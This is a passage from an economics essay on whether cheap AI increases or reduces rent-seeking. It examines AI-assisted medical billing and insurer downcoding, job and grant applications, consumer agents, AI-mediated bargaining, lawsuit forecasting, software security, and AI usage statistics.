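AI companies are spending more to influence policy, but this is ordinary lobbying about AI and doesn't show that AI has made lobbying cheaper. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, so the companies had more to gain or lose. They disagree about regulation,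 with some favouring more oversight, so they may be partly lobbying against each other.

Election spending is much larger. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The centre campaigns for tighter limits on political money, and it treats the donations as an attempt to buy favourable policy. The total is still small next to the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, each worth close to $1 trillion, so Tullock's puzzle applies to them too. Industries such as trucking or dairy farming would be a better test of whether cheap AI is increasing lobbying, because they can buy the same tools but have much less at stake in AI laws.

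## What happens when AI both writes and checks claims?

A health insurer has to pay or refuse each AI-written claim it receives, and either choice costs money, whereas a planning officer can note a weak AI-written objection and do nothing more. Medical billing shows what happens when both sides of a routine exchange have similar tools, because American hospitals and doctors now use AI to write claims and insurers use it to check them. AI also helps people write job and grant applications, where it does a different kind of harm.

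### How a visit becomes a payment

American doctors who charge by the visit choose a code for how complicated each visit was, and level 5 pays the most. Hospitals mostly get one payment per stay, based on the stay's diagnosis-related group, and many groups pay more for patients with complications. A secondary diagnosis, meaning a condition other than the one that brought the patient in, can move the stay into a better-paid tier. If a birth paid $9,000 and a birth with a complication paid $12,000, one extra line on the claim would be worth $3,000 to the hospital.

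An ambient AI scribe listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note. AI coding software then searches the note, the laboratory results and the rest of the record for conditions that the hospital can bill for. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky point out in *Policy brief* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025) that busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions or understate how hard a decision was, so a fuller claim may just be more accurate.

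Some of this work is productive. Scribes reduce burnout among doctors, and a fuller record may help the next doctor who sees the patient. Upcoding, which means recording a patient as sicker than the facts support to collect more, is rent-seeking. Many claims fall in between. For example, nurses may have treated a complication that nobody would have written down in the past. When software records it, the hospital legitimately collects another $3,000, the patient gets the same care as before, and the insurer's customers cover the extra payment through their premiums. The private return is $3,000, but the social return is close to zero unless somebody uses the better record.

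### The insurers' analysis

The most detailed evidence comes from the insurers' side. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) is a study by researchers at Blue Health Intelligence, the data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that covers one in three Americans. It covers hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025, counting only those in groups with more than one tier. In the tenth of hospitals where complex coding grew most, the share of stays in a higher tier rose from 46.8 to 59.8 per cent. In the other hospitals it rose from 51.2 to 55.4 per cent.

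The researchers picked the first group for its large increase, so it was bound to look unusual. Those hospitals also started 4.4 points below the rest, which suggests that some had been recording too little. Catching up with the others' 2025 level would have taken 8.6 points, about two thirds of the rise, but it can't explain why they finished 4.4 points ahead.

Wennberg and colleagues estimate that coding accounted for about a fifth of the 9 per cent rise in hospital costs per member between 2023 and 2024. They compared actual costs with what the insurers would have paid if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–23 level. This method also counts any real increase in illness as coding.

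The association went further in a press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, estimating that about $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending "may be tied" to more aggressive, AI-enabled coding. The researchers' brief does not derive either figure and covers only inpatient stays, so the outpatient estimate has less support.

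In September 2026 the association published another estimate, which put its members' extra costs between 2023 and 2025 at $942 million. About 70 per cent of that came from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into higher-paying categories, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). Some of these diagnoses can rest on a single laboratory value, which software finds easily. Razia Hashmi, the association's head of clinical affairs, told reporters there "may be an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding was more likely (Muoio, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, 2026).

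The first analysis inferred some hospitals' AI use from their billing. According to the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, the team began with hospitals that had publicly disclosed using AI, or whose vendor had, and then found others with similar billing patterns. A hospital whose coding rose for some other reason could therefore be included in the AI total. The timing also fits imperfectly, because the fast-growing hospitals had already gained 3.5 of their 13 points by early 2023, before what Wennberg and colleagues treat as significant AI adoption. Government inspectors had found a similar drift towards expensive stays between 2014 and 2019 in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

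### Anaemia without transfusions

To find out whether patients were really sicker, the researchers needed a diagnosis whose treatment also appears on claims. They chose anaemia caused by heavy bleeding in childbirth, which doctors often treat with a blood transfusion. The table shows the share of maternity stays with this diagnosis and the share with a transfusion.

| Hospitals | Anaemia, spring 2022 | Anaemia, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
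|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia diagnoses grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| All others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the first group, 8.3 more women per hundred had the diagnosis, but only 0.4 more had a transfusion. Wennberg and colleagues conclude that the coding changed but not the care, and estimate the extra cost at $22 million.

Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA), a professional body for people who run hospital finances, objects that doctors treat many cases of anaemia with iron or only monitor them, according to HFMA's *Payer study* (2026). The table gives this objection some support. In 2022 the fast-growing hospitals gave one transfusion for every five anaemia diagnoses, and the others gave one for every seven. By 2025 the fast-growing hospitals gave one for every ten. They seem to have diagnosed anaemia unusually sparingly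 at first and somewhat more freely than the rest by the end, a less dramatic change than a tripling of the diagnosis suggests.

An audit of patients' charts provides stronger evidence of upcoding. At one hospital system, the share of maternity stays with the diagnosis rose from 2.9 to 23.5 per cent between 2022 and 2024. The insurer's staff reviewed cases with an obstetrician and found that fewer than 20 per cent met the clinical criteria. Better record-keeping can't explain the rest. However, the auditors worked for the insurer, which pays the bills, and the system was one of the largest outliers in the country, so we can't infer much about ordinary hospitals from the result.

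### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published in August, calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated. It argues that patients are older and sicker, that simple cases have moved out of hospital wards, and that coding rules have changed. It also credits AI with making records more accurate and says people still check the codes. As evidence, it reports that the case-mix index, which tracks the average severity of hospitals' cases, rose about 5 per cent between 2019 and 2024. But that index is based on the same diagnosis-related groups, so more aggressive coding would raise it too. Sicker patients could well explain the slow rise at most hospitals, but they are a poor explanation for a 13-point jump at a tenth of them in under three years.

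The hospitals also accuse insurers of upcoding. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a fixed amount per member, and pays more for members with more recorded illnesses. The hospital association cites an estimate by Congress's Medicare advisers that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. So insurers, like hospitals, have an incentive to record more diagnoses when doing so raises their income.

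Better evidence on what AI does comes from a study of 1,565 doctors and 1.2 million outpatient visits at the University of California, San Francisco. Doctors who used AI scribes billed 1.81 more units of work a week than colleagues without them, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor, according to DHI's *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026). They also saw about 0.8 more patients a week, which is productive, and insurers did not refuse more of their claims. The researchers could not tell whether the rest of the increase came from extra services, more accurate coding or exaggeration. A review of Suki's scribe found a gain of $1,004 per provider per month, about four times as much.

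### Insurers mark claims down

Insurers have responded with downcoding, which means paying a claim at a lower level than the doctor billed. In October 2025, the insurer Cigna began paying some level 4 and 5 visits one level lower when it judged that the claim did not show enough complexity. According to Pierce's *Cigna Clarifies Terms, Conditions of Its High-Level E/M Downcoding Policy*, the policy is meant for doctors who bill at high levels more often than their peers, and Cigna expected it to affect fewer than 3 per cent of providers. Cigna required doctors to fax their appeal documents. A doctor who appeals five decisions and shows that at least 80 per cent of the bills were right can be exempted from the policy.

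The American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *Cigna temporarily pauses downcoding policy* reported that the insurer had paused the policy. But Cigna said the policy took effect as planned except for some plans in California, according to Becker's *Cigna debuts controversial downcoding policy, on hold for California HMO plans*.

Comparing doctors' billing with their peers' catches those who adopt AI first. If software raises everyone's billing codes at once, no doctor stands out, and insurers have to cut rates for everyone instead. Dai and colleagues call this a coding arms race and expect it to erode the early gains.

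In a hypothetical example, two practices each see 100 patients, and an insurer pays $100 for a simple visit and $150 for a complex one. Each practice codes half its visits as complex and earns $12,500. The first buys an AI scribe, codes 20 more visits as complex and earns $13,500. The insurer then cuts all its rates by about 4 per cent to bring its total spending back to $25,000. The first practice now earns $12,981 and the second $12,019, though neither has changed how it treats patients. If the second practice buys a scribe too, and the insurer cuts rates again, both are back at $12,500, minus what each pays for its scribe.

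Practices that can't afford the software, or are slow to buy it, therefore pay for the gains of those that use it. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites government data suggesting that such providers are disproportionately small, rural and independent.

The example assumes the insurer holds its total spending steady. If the total rises, employers and workers pay higher premiums. In the basic Tullock contest, rivals compete for a fixed prize, but here the prize grows with each successful claim. The consultancy PwC expects the cost of treating patients on employer plans to rise by 9 per cent in 2027. Its estimate relies on actuaries at 27 insurers, nearly 70 per cent of whom ranked AI documentation and coding among their three main cost pressures, according to DHI. But PwC attributes more of the increase to labour, supplies and patients' overall use of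 care than to AI documentation and coding.

### Requests for approval

Insurers also check many treatments in advance, through prior authorization. This is partly productive, because it stops some care that would not help, and it may reduce medical and drug spending by as much as 5 per cent. But each round of a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. Requirements also vary widely between insurers. Of the more than 5,000 procedures that need approval from at least one of four large insurers, only 3 per cent need it from all four.

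In January 2026 the Peterson institute brought together leaders from hospitals, insurers, technology firms, investors and federal agencies to discuss AI in this process. Providers' tools fill in forms, justify treatments and write appeals, while insurers' tools sort and assess the requests. Several participants said they had seen "bot wars", in which automated messages prompt more automated messages. "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing," one provider complained. These remarks come from a private meeting, and the institute did not count the messages. It said there was no evidence yet that the average cost per claim was lower once the price of the AI is included.

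More appeals may be worth their cost. Providers and patients appeal only 12 per cent of Medicare Advantage denials, but insurers overturn 82 per cent of those appealed. Out of 1,000 denials, that means 120 appeals, of which about 98 succeed, and 880 denials that nobody challenges. If AI made appeals easy enough that people challenged those 880 too, the extra appeals would cost at most about $70,000, at $60 to $80 a round for both sides combined. If half succeeded, 440 patients would get treatment they were entitled to, at a cost of no more than $160 each. If only one in twenty succeeded, it would cost up to $1,600 each. People probably appeal their strongest cases first, so the success rate would fall, but nobody knows how far.

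AI can shorten the process when the two sides would agree if they had the same information. The institute describes systems that check a request against the insurer's rules while the patient is still in the room. A scan that meets the criteria gets immediate approval. If a document is missing, the doctor learns this at once instead of receiving a denial a week later. If a doctor asks for 18 sessions of physiotherapy and the guideline supports 12, the system can offer to approve 12 and list what it would need to approve the rest. In a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, the company Optum reported 88 per cent fewer appeals and 68 per cent fewer denials for missing information, though these are its own results for one programme.

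Here AI reduces a transaction cost, and both sides gain. But when a doctor requests an expensive cancer drug for an unapproved use, the doctor and the insurer may want different answers, and the criteria leave room for judgement. A better argument from one side then prompts a better reply from the other, and the effects of the two tools mostly cancel out. Anaemia claims could belong in either group. If hospitals and insurers agreed in advance on the blood test result that justifies the diagnosis, software on both sides would reach the same answer. Otherwise, they will argue case by case.

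### When the writing was the evidence

An employer who doubts a cover letter has less to go on than an insurer who doubts a diagnosis and can look at the patient's chart, because part of what the letter used to show was that the applicant had taken the trouble to write it. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), by Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, studies this using data from Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for short jobs. Before language models, clients would pay noticeably more to hire someone whose application was tailored to the job, and tailoring was a sign of ability. The paper then simulates the extreme case in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, clients hire the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

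*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies an online job platform that gave workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with access wrote better-tailored letters and got more callbacks. But the link between tailoring and callbacks became about half as strong, and employers relied more on people's past work on the platform. That is sensible, though it probably makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

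The harm differs from that in billing because the client still hires one person for one fee. Suppose the job pays $1,000, the best of ten applicants would do work worth $1,500 to the client, and an average applicant's work would be worth $1,200. If the client can no longer tell them apart, the expected loss is $300, and unlike with an inflated bill, nobody gains what the client loses. But each applicant also saves the time it used to take to write an application letter. If that time was worth $20, the ten applicants save $200 in total, so society is $100 worse off. With more applicants or more similar ones, the saving could be larger than the loss, as Frankel and Kartik's model of signalling suggests.

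Giving the employer AI too does not undo the damage. Software can read and rank a thousand letters, but if one model wrote most of them, their text gives it little basis for ranking. It can help more by checking things that AI did not write, such as completed projects or a short supervised test.

Reviewers can judge whether a proposed experiment makes sense no matter who wrote the grant proposal, so AI writing reduces the value of proposals less than that of cover letters. But grant budgets are usually fixed, so more proposals don't bring in more money. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, reported in 2025 that one scientist had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact of US Federal Research Funding* (Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that proposals with more signs of AI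 writing were more similar to recently funded projects. They were also more likely to win funding at the National Institutes of Health, but not at the National Science Foundation, which funds most other fields. The study can't show whether AI made proposals more conventional or whether scientists with conventional ideas used it more.

The larger burden may fall on the reviewers, who are mostly scientists. If a funder with 100 grants to give receives 1,000 proposals instead of 500, and three reviewers each spend four hours on every proposal, the extra reading takes 6,000 hours that they could have spent on research. The funder still awards 100 grants, so the extra reading is worthwhile only if the additional proposals include better ideas than the ones it would have funded anyway.

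## Could cheap AI shrink rent-seeking instead?

Hospitals and insurers had staff to argue for them long before AI, so the new tools mostly gave each side more capacity to argue. Many other rents exist because the person paying them has no time to argue, and cheap AI could remove some of these. It could also help people strike bargains, agree on the likely outcome of a lawsuit, or build defences that leave an attacker nothing to take.

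### Rents that depend on impatience

Suppose a shop owes a customer a $30 refund, but claiming it takes an hour that the customer values at $40. The customer gives up and the shop keeps the money. A company can create such rents on purpose, for example by letting people cancel only by phone. The programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot in *The Last Gasps of the Rent Seeking Class*, argues that cable companies and insurers have long profited this way, because they can hire cheap staff to waste a customer's more expensive time.

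AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, change this calculation. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* (2026) describes a working mother who used to give up on awkward returns and got $250 back once an agent handled them. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) follows Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston who had Meta's agent Muse call companies for him. It cancelled one subscription and negotiated another down, saving about $500 a year. Muse also found that shirts he had just bought were now on sale. When the shop refused to match the price, Muse suggested asking for a one-time exception, and Lindsey got $54.11. That refund was closer to rent-seeking, since the shop owed him nothing.

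In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues think AI agents are most likely to reduce rents where firms profit from customers' mistakes. For instance, many people choose a phone contract that doesn't suit how much they use their phones, and an agent could pick the right one.

Cheap claims can also prevent disputes. The company that keeps a tenant's $300 deposit gains $300 if nobody files. Suppose an AI assistant makes filing worthwhile, and the tenant would win 90 per cent of the time if both sides put in equal effort. By the lottery formula, the company would spend $27 on argument and $20 on starting, to keep an average of $30 of the deposit. It does better to return the deposit, and then nobody spends anything. If the case is evenly balanced, however, the company still expects to gain $55 by keeping the money and fighting. Cheap claims therefore end disputes where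 the rights are clear and the adjudicator is good at recognising them. In other cases they produce the longer contests that the earlier models predict.

### How sellers respond

Fees from inattentive customers often subsidize a low advertised price. If agents help some customers avoid the fees, sellers may raise the price for everyone, including people without agents.

*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) tested this in a simulated car rental market where language models played the renters, their assistants and six sellers. The sellers charged about $70 a day, $10 below cost. They made up the difference with a refuelling charge of up to $15 and a pre-ticked add-on of up to $12, which renters could cancel online before a deadline. Renters without an assistant cancelled in time on 36 per cent of rentals. An assistant with permission to cancel raised that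 to 97 per cent.

Assistants saved their users $13.70 a day when sellers changed nothing, and $8.70 once sellers could adapt. Sellers responded by raising the daily rate by $4.40 and cutting the fees. In Huang and Xiao's simpler forecast, which used no language models, people without assistants paid $3.60 more a day. In the full simulation, they paid about the same as before, partly because a seller who drops a fee drops it for everyone.

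Of the $8.70, $5.00 came from cheaper bills, which is mostly a transfer from sellers. The other $3.70 is a real saving, because it came from renters who would otherwise have failed to book a car and taken taxis. The simulated renters opened the terms on more than 80 per cent of days, while at most 1 per cent of real shoppers open a licence agreement, so the result may not carry over to customers who never open the terms.

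Sellers could also make cancelling harder. When a simulated seller accepted cancellations only by phone, assisted renters cancelled in time on 13 per cent of rentals. Muse can make phone calls, so this obstacle may not last. But NPR reports that Wells Fargo, the American bank, now reserves the right to block AI tools from customers' accounts. Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to disguise their prices in more sophisticated ways. They point out that many economists once expected the internet to make sellers charge the same price for the same thing, and it largely didn't.

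It also matters who runs the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that customers bring themselves from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to visitors and may use to steer them. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) presents a model in which an AI shopping agent leaves consumers better off overall only under some conditions, and some of those who switch products end up worse off. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on Shahidi and colleagues' work, warns that large platforms can keep switching costs high by restricting which agents may communicate with each other. In that case the rent remains and goes to the platform. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* adds that agents are ideal for surveillance pricing, in which a firm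 uses personal data to work out how much each customer will pay.

Sellers can buy agents as well. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) simulated markets in which AI agents set prices for sellers of identical products. Consumers kept from 15 to 95 per cent of the gains from trade, depending on which agents the sellers used. The total gain was the same in every case, so the choice of agent affected only how consumers and sellers split it.

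Agents can also crowd each other out. Hotz imagines asking an agent to reserve tables at ten restaurants and choosing later. Each diner gains a little flexibility, but nine restaurants hold tables that go unused. Restaurants would probably respond by charging for reservations, so people who wanted only one table would pay too.

### Bargaining instead of fighting

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can settle many conflicts by agreement if bargaining takes little time or money. Suppose a workshop would earn $3,000 from running late shifts this summer, and the noise would cost its neighbour $2,000. If the neighbour has a legal right to quiet, the workshop can pay, say, $2,500 for permission, and both come out ahead. If the workshop has the right to make noise, the neighbour would offer at most $2,000 to stop it, so the shifts go ahead. If the noise cost the neighbour $4,000 instead,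 the shifts would not run under either rule. The legal rule affects who pays, but the parties reach the more valuable outcome either way.

This works only if arranging the deal costs less than the two sides gain from it. Here they gain only $1,000, so if a lawyer charges $1,500 to draw up the agreement, they won't make the deal, and a right to quiet blocks the shifts. If an AI agent draws it up for $5, they make the deal.

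In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes extending this to millions of small conflicts. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, residents want to charge a delivery truck for diesel fumes on their street because one of them has a child with asthma. The truck's agent either pays the fee or chooses another route. If a woman in labour needs the same road, her neighbours' agents waive the charge. Krier expects such deals to replace many blunt bans and the political fights over them. Britain's research agency ARIA has a programme on similar ideas, in which agents find partners, negotiate and check agreements for people (Obadia 2026).

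Agreements among many people are harder. Say a developer would gain $150,000 from a building that costs each of ten homeowners $10,000. That leaves $50,000 to share, but everyone has to agree. If two owners each hold out for $40,000, the total demand reaches $160,000 and the project fails. Krier suggests that owners privately tell a shared program the least they would accept. The program then makes the developer a single offer and pays every owner the same price. He argues that owners would have no reason to exaggerate, because a higher figure wouldn't raise their payment.

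That depends on how the program sets the price. If it has to satisfy every owner, all ten get the highest figure any of them names, so an owner who suspects the developer can afford more has a reason to exaggerate. If the developer names a fixed price in advance, such as $12,000, owners have no reason to lie. But the project then fails if one owner would lose $13,000, even though the developer could have afforded more.

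Faster computers don't remove this problem, because it comes from private information. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and either valuation could be higher, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. An agent that serves its owner faithfully will keep the owner's lowest acceptable price secret. Shahidi and colleagues add that if an agent bargains better with more computing power, the agent's own price could rise with the stakes. The two sides could then spend part of the gain from a deal competing over how to divide it.

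Unclear rights are a more serious problem for the claim that bargaining will shrink rent-seeking. Before the workshop and its neighbour can make a deal, they need to know whether the law favours noise or quiet. If they expect to bargain afterwards and settle on a payment of $2,500, the ruling is worth $2,500 to each of them, and by the lottery formula they would spend a total of $1,250 fighting over it. If they couldn't bargain, the ruling would be worth $3,000 to the workshop and $2,000 to the neighbour, and they would spend $1,200. Cheap bargaining ensures that the shifts run, but it slightly increases spending on the fight over the rule.

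Krier accepts that somebody has to decide who initially holds each right, and would leave this to existing law and democratic politics. His proposal could replace a lot of wasteful conflict where the law is settled, as with land ownership. When the law is unsettled, people would instead fight over rights in courts and legislatures, where cheap AI is already adding to the workload.

Bargaining also needs institutions that agents don't seem to build for themselves. Imas and Krishnan gave each AI agent one good and the goal of getting another. Barter worked among a few agents, but with 8 to 12, more than half of the trades failed. Adding a central planner or letting the agents issue IOUs helped little. When they gave the agents money and an exchange, every agent got the good it was assigned to get.

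### Lawsuits that both sides can predict

People settle lawsuits by comparing an offer with what they expect from a trial, so better predictions could keep more disputes out of court. The standard account comes from Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. Let *p* be the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins, and *d* the defendant's estimate of the same chance. If *J* is the sum at stake, *C* the two sides' combined cost of a trial and *S* their combined cost of settling, the case goes to trial when

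*p* − *d* > (*C* − *S*)/*J*.

In a dispute over $100,000 where a trial costs each side $20,000 and settling costs each $5,000, the two sides go to court if the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the defendant's by more than 30 percentage points. If the plaintiff puts that chance at 70 per cent and the defendant puts it at 30, the plaintiff wants at least $55,000 and the defendant will pay at most $45,000, so they go to court. If a reliable forecast persuades both that the chance is 50 per cent, the plaintiff will accept $35,000 and the defendant will pay up to $65,000, so they settle and save $30,000 between them.

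The two sides of a lawsuit disagree most about the plaintiff's chance of winning when the case is close. Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* illustrates this with a defendant who reads the evidence one standard deviation more favourably to its own side than the plaintiff does. If the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the line between winning and losing, their estimates differ by 34 percentage points. If the plaintiff already thinks the case is well on the losing side, they differ by about 2 points. As both sides read the evidence more accurately, these gaps shrink and the trial rate falls towards zero.

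AI may also make trials cheaper, which could make settlement less likely. If trial and settlement costs both fall by four fifths in the example above, the threshold drops from 30 points to 6. A forecast that narrowed the disagreement from 40 points to 10 would then no longer prevent a trial, although the trial would cost much less. But if the sides buy more argument as it gets cheaper and spend as much as before, as in the basic contest model, the threshold stays at 30 and the forecast leads to a settlement.

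*Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations* (Gans, 2024) models who would pay for such a forecast. If the parties agree on the odds, they settle without it. If they disagree enough that they would otherwise go to trial, one of them may buy it and reveal the result if it's favourable. If the buyer stays silent, the other side infers that the result was bad, so the case settles either way. Gans assumes that the forecast is always right and that each side knows when the other has bought one.

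Real forecasts are much weaker. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on filings from 102,721 American cases to predict whether each would end in a win, a loss or a settlement. It was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for always guessing settlement. When it gave a win or a loss a chance of more than 90 per cent, it was right at least 95 per cent of the time, but it was that confident about only one document in twenty. More information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved predictions in the clearer cases but barely helped in the hardest ones, where the parties are most likely to disagree.

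Settlement was also most common when outcomes were moderately predictable. About a quarter of the documents with the clearest forecasts came from cases that settled, compared with more than half of those with low to moderate uncertainty and about a third of the most uncertain. This is partly because of how Lera and colleagues measured uncertainty. But many clear cases probably end without a settlement because one side never contests them, as when a debtor ignores a lawsuit, and a better forecast wouldn't save much in those cases.

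Cases also go to trial because one side knows something the other doesn't. A hospital may know that a nurse forgot to record a dose, and the patient can't learn this from a program trained on public filings. Among cases where the facts come to light, the clear ones seem more likely to settle. Klerman and Lee cite a study by Studdert and Mello in which experts reviewed medical malpractice files. Only 10 per cent of the claims involving a real error went to trial, against 23 per cent of the rest.

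People who ask a chatbot may get worse forecasts than these. If it overstates each side's chances, their estimates move further apart and a trial becomes more likely. A forecast reduces conflict only if both sides trust it, so forecasts from programs that each side has tuned to its own case won't help.

### Defences that last

Once a flaw in a computer program is fixed, nobody can use it against an updated copy, and one repair can protect millions of users. A lawyer who answers one argument, by contrast, doesn't stop the opponent from making another. If attackers and defenders search the same program with the same AI, and the defenders repair what they find before release, each search leaves attackers fewer flaws to exploit. In Glode and Ordoñez's terms, an extra unit of taking then achieves less, which gives firms reason to move resources back to creating.

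AI is already finding software flaws quickly. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), people had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

The steady share suggests that attackers haven't become better at turning a known flaw into an attack, but it doesn't show that they are losing. If the total number of flaws doubles while the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from under 700 to about 1,400.

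Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that a VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-discovered flaws counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Until a repair reaches users, a published flaw can help an attacker as much as a defender.

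Mathematical proof offers a stronger defence, because it can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). Such work used to take a great deal of labour, and proving the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

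A proof covers only the property it states. For example, one proof shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it doesn't stop a thief who has tricked an employee into giving away a password. Programmers also keep writing new code, increasingly with AI, and each new program needs its own proof. Software security therefore becomes less wasteful only if proofs and repairs spread faster than new flaws.

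Few legal or commercial disputes can be settled by anything like a proof, but some have a test that both sides can accept in advance, such as a blood test result for anaemia claims.

### Telling the two views apart

Online refunds would make a good test, because agents already handle them and shops keep records. If agents are removing a friction rent, claims should rise, then fall as shops start paying what they owe without argument, and customers should keep receiving a high share of the refunds they are owed. In an arms race, claims, refusals and appeals would all keep growing, and that share would barely change. Researchers would also have to check whether shops had raised their prices and whether customers without agents were paying more.

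For litigation, the useful comparison is between similar disputes of similar value before and after both sides had forecasting tools. If prediction has the effect Priest and Klein's model implies, more of the later disputes should end early, with fewer filings on each side. A rise in settlements alone wouldn't show this, since defendants also settle to avoid the cost of answering large numbers of documents.

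After a program's makers start using AI to search for flaws and prove code correct, attackers should exploit fewer flaws in it, even as their own tools improve. If the number of exploited flaws stays level while both sides spend more on computing, their extra searching is mostly cancelling out.

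## How much AI work now goes into each kind of activity?

Courts, shops and software makers could each check their own records for wasteful contests, but no official statistic divides AI use as a whole into productive work and rent-seeking. The best substitutes are AI companies' usage data and surveys of workers. These show that software is the largest identifiable use and that use in law and sales has been growing fast, but they show much less about what people are trying to achieve.

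### Why official statistics can't separate the two

National accounts record what people pay for, whatever the purpose. If two neighbours each pay a lawyer $10,000 to argue over a strip of land worth $15,000, the $20,000 counts as consumption and adds to GDP, though there is no more land than before. If the neighbours were companies, the fees would count as a business cost, so law firms would seem to have produced $20,000 more and their clients $20,000 less. The figures would look the same if the lawyers had drafted supply contracts instead. Statisticians usually value a court's output at what the court costs to run, so a court that hires clerks to read extra filings seems to produce more.

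AI also moves some of this activity out of the national accounts. Someone who uses a $20 subscription to write a 40-page complaint adds at most $20 to GDP, because GDP leaves out unpaid time. The same person may use the subscription to write a lesson plan, so even a complete record of AI spending wouldn't show how much went to each use.

### What people ask AI to do

In its Economic Index reports, Anthropic tracks how people use its Claude models by matching samples of conversations to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. In November 2025, computing tasks, mostly coding, made up 34 per cent of conversations in the Claude app and 46 per cent of traffic through the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software (Anthropic, 2026). Education came next in the app, at 15 per cent, and office and administrative work made up 13 per cent of API traffic.

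Three months later, two kinds of automated work had at least doubled their share of API traffic, as Anthropic (2026) reported in March, though those shares may still be small. They were sales outreach, such as finding likely customers and drafting cold emails, and trading, such as monitoring markets and proposing investments. Both can be productive, since a cold email sometimes tells a buyer about something useful, but in both, rivals also compete for the same customers or profits.

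Anthropic's June report (2026) sorted conversations by what they produced. Explanations were the most common at 17 per cent, followed by documents and reports at 15 per cent and guidance at 11 per cent. These categories don't separate productive work from rent-seeking, since a safety manual and a threatening letter could both count as documents. The shares also weight every conversation equally. Among work conversations, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median, and an explanation takes about a fifth as many as the median. One app therefore uses about as many tokens as 15 explanations, so counting conversations understates how much AI work goes into software.

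Some software is unproductive too. A trading firm, for example, may want a program only to trade at an out-of-date price before its rivals do. Quantitative trading was among the subjects that increased most at weekends in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, explain why it is hard to infer people's purposes from chat logs. They asked a representative sample of American workers which of their tasks they did with AI, and compared the answers with task data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. The companies' classifications are based on the text of a conversation, usually without the user's occupation, so they tend to be generic. More than 15 per cent of the ChatGPT conversations were labelled as editing written materials, a task that belongs to the occupations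 of only 2.4 per cent of workers. That label would cover both a lawyer editing a hopeless claim and a biologist editing a paper.

Knowing the user's occupation would help only partly. Chin and Richmond's *Work at the Frontier* (2026) found that 16.8 per cent of work-related ChatGPT messages were about tasks that people associate with an occupation other than the user's. The share was 43.5 per cent among messages specific to some occupation. A small-business owner, for example, might ask ChatGPT to review a contract. OpenAI has since released data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries (*ChatGPT’s expanding world of work*, 2026), which researchers can use to see where an activity is growing. But a category such as analysing business data covers both a shop that wants to waste less food and one that wants to find customers who won't notice a fee.

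### Which industries and departments use it

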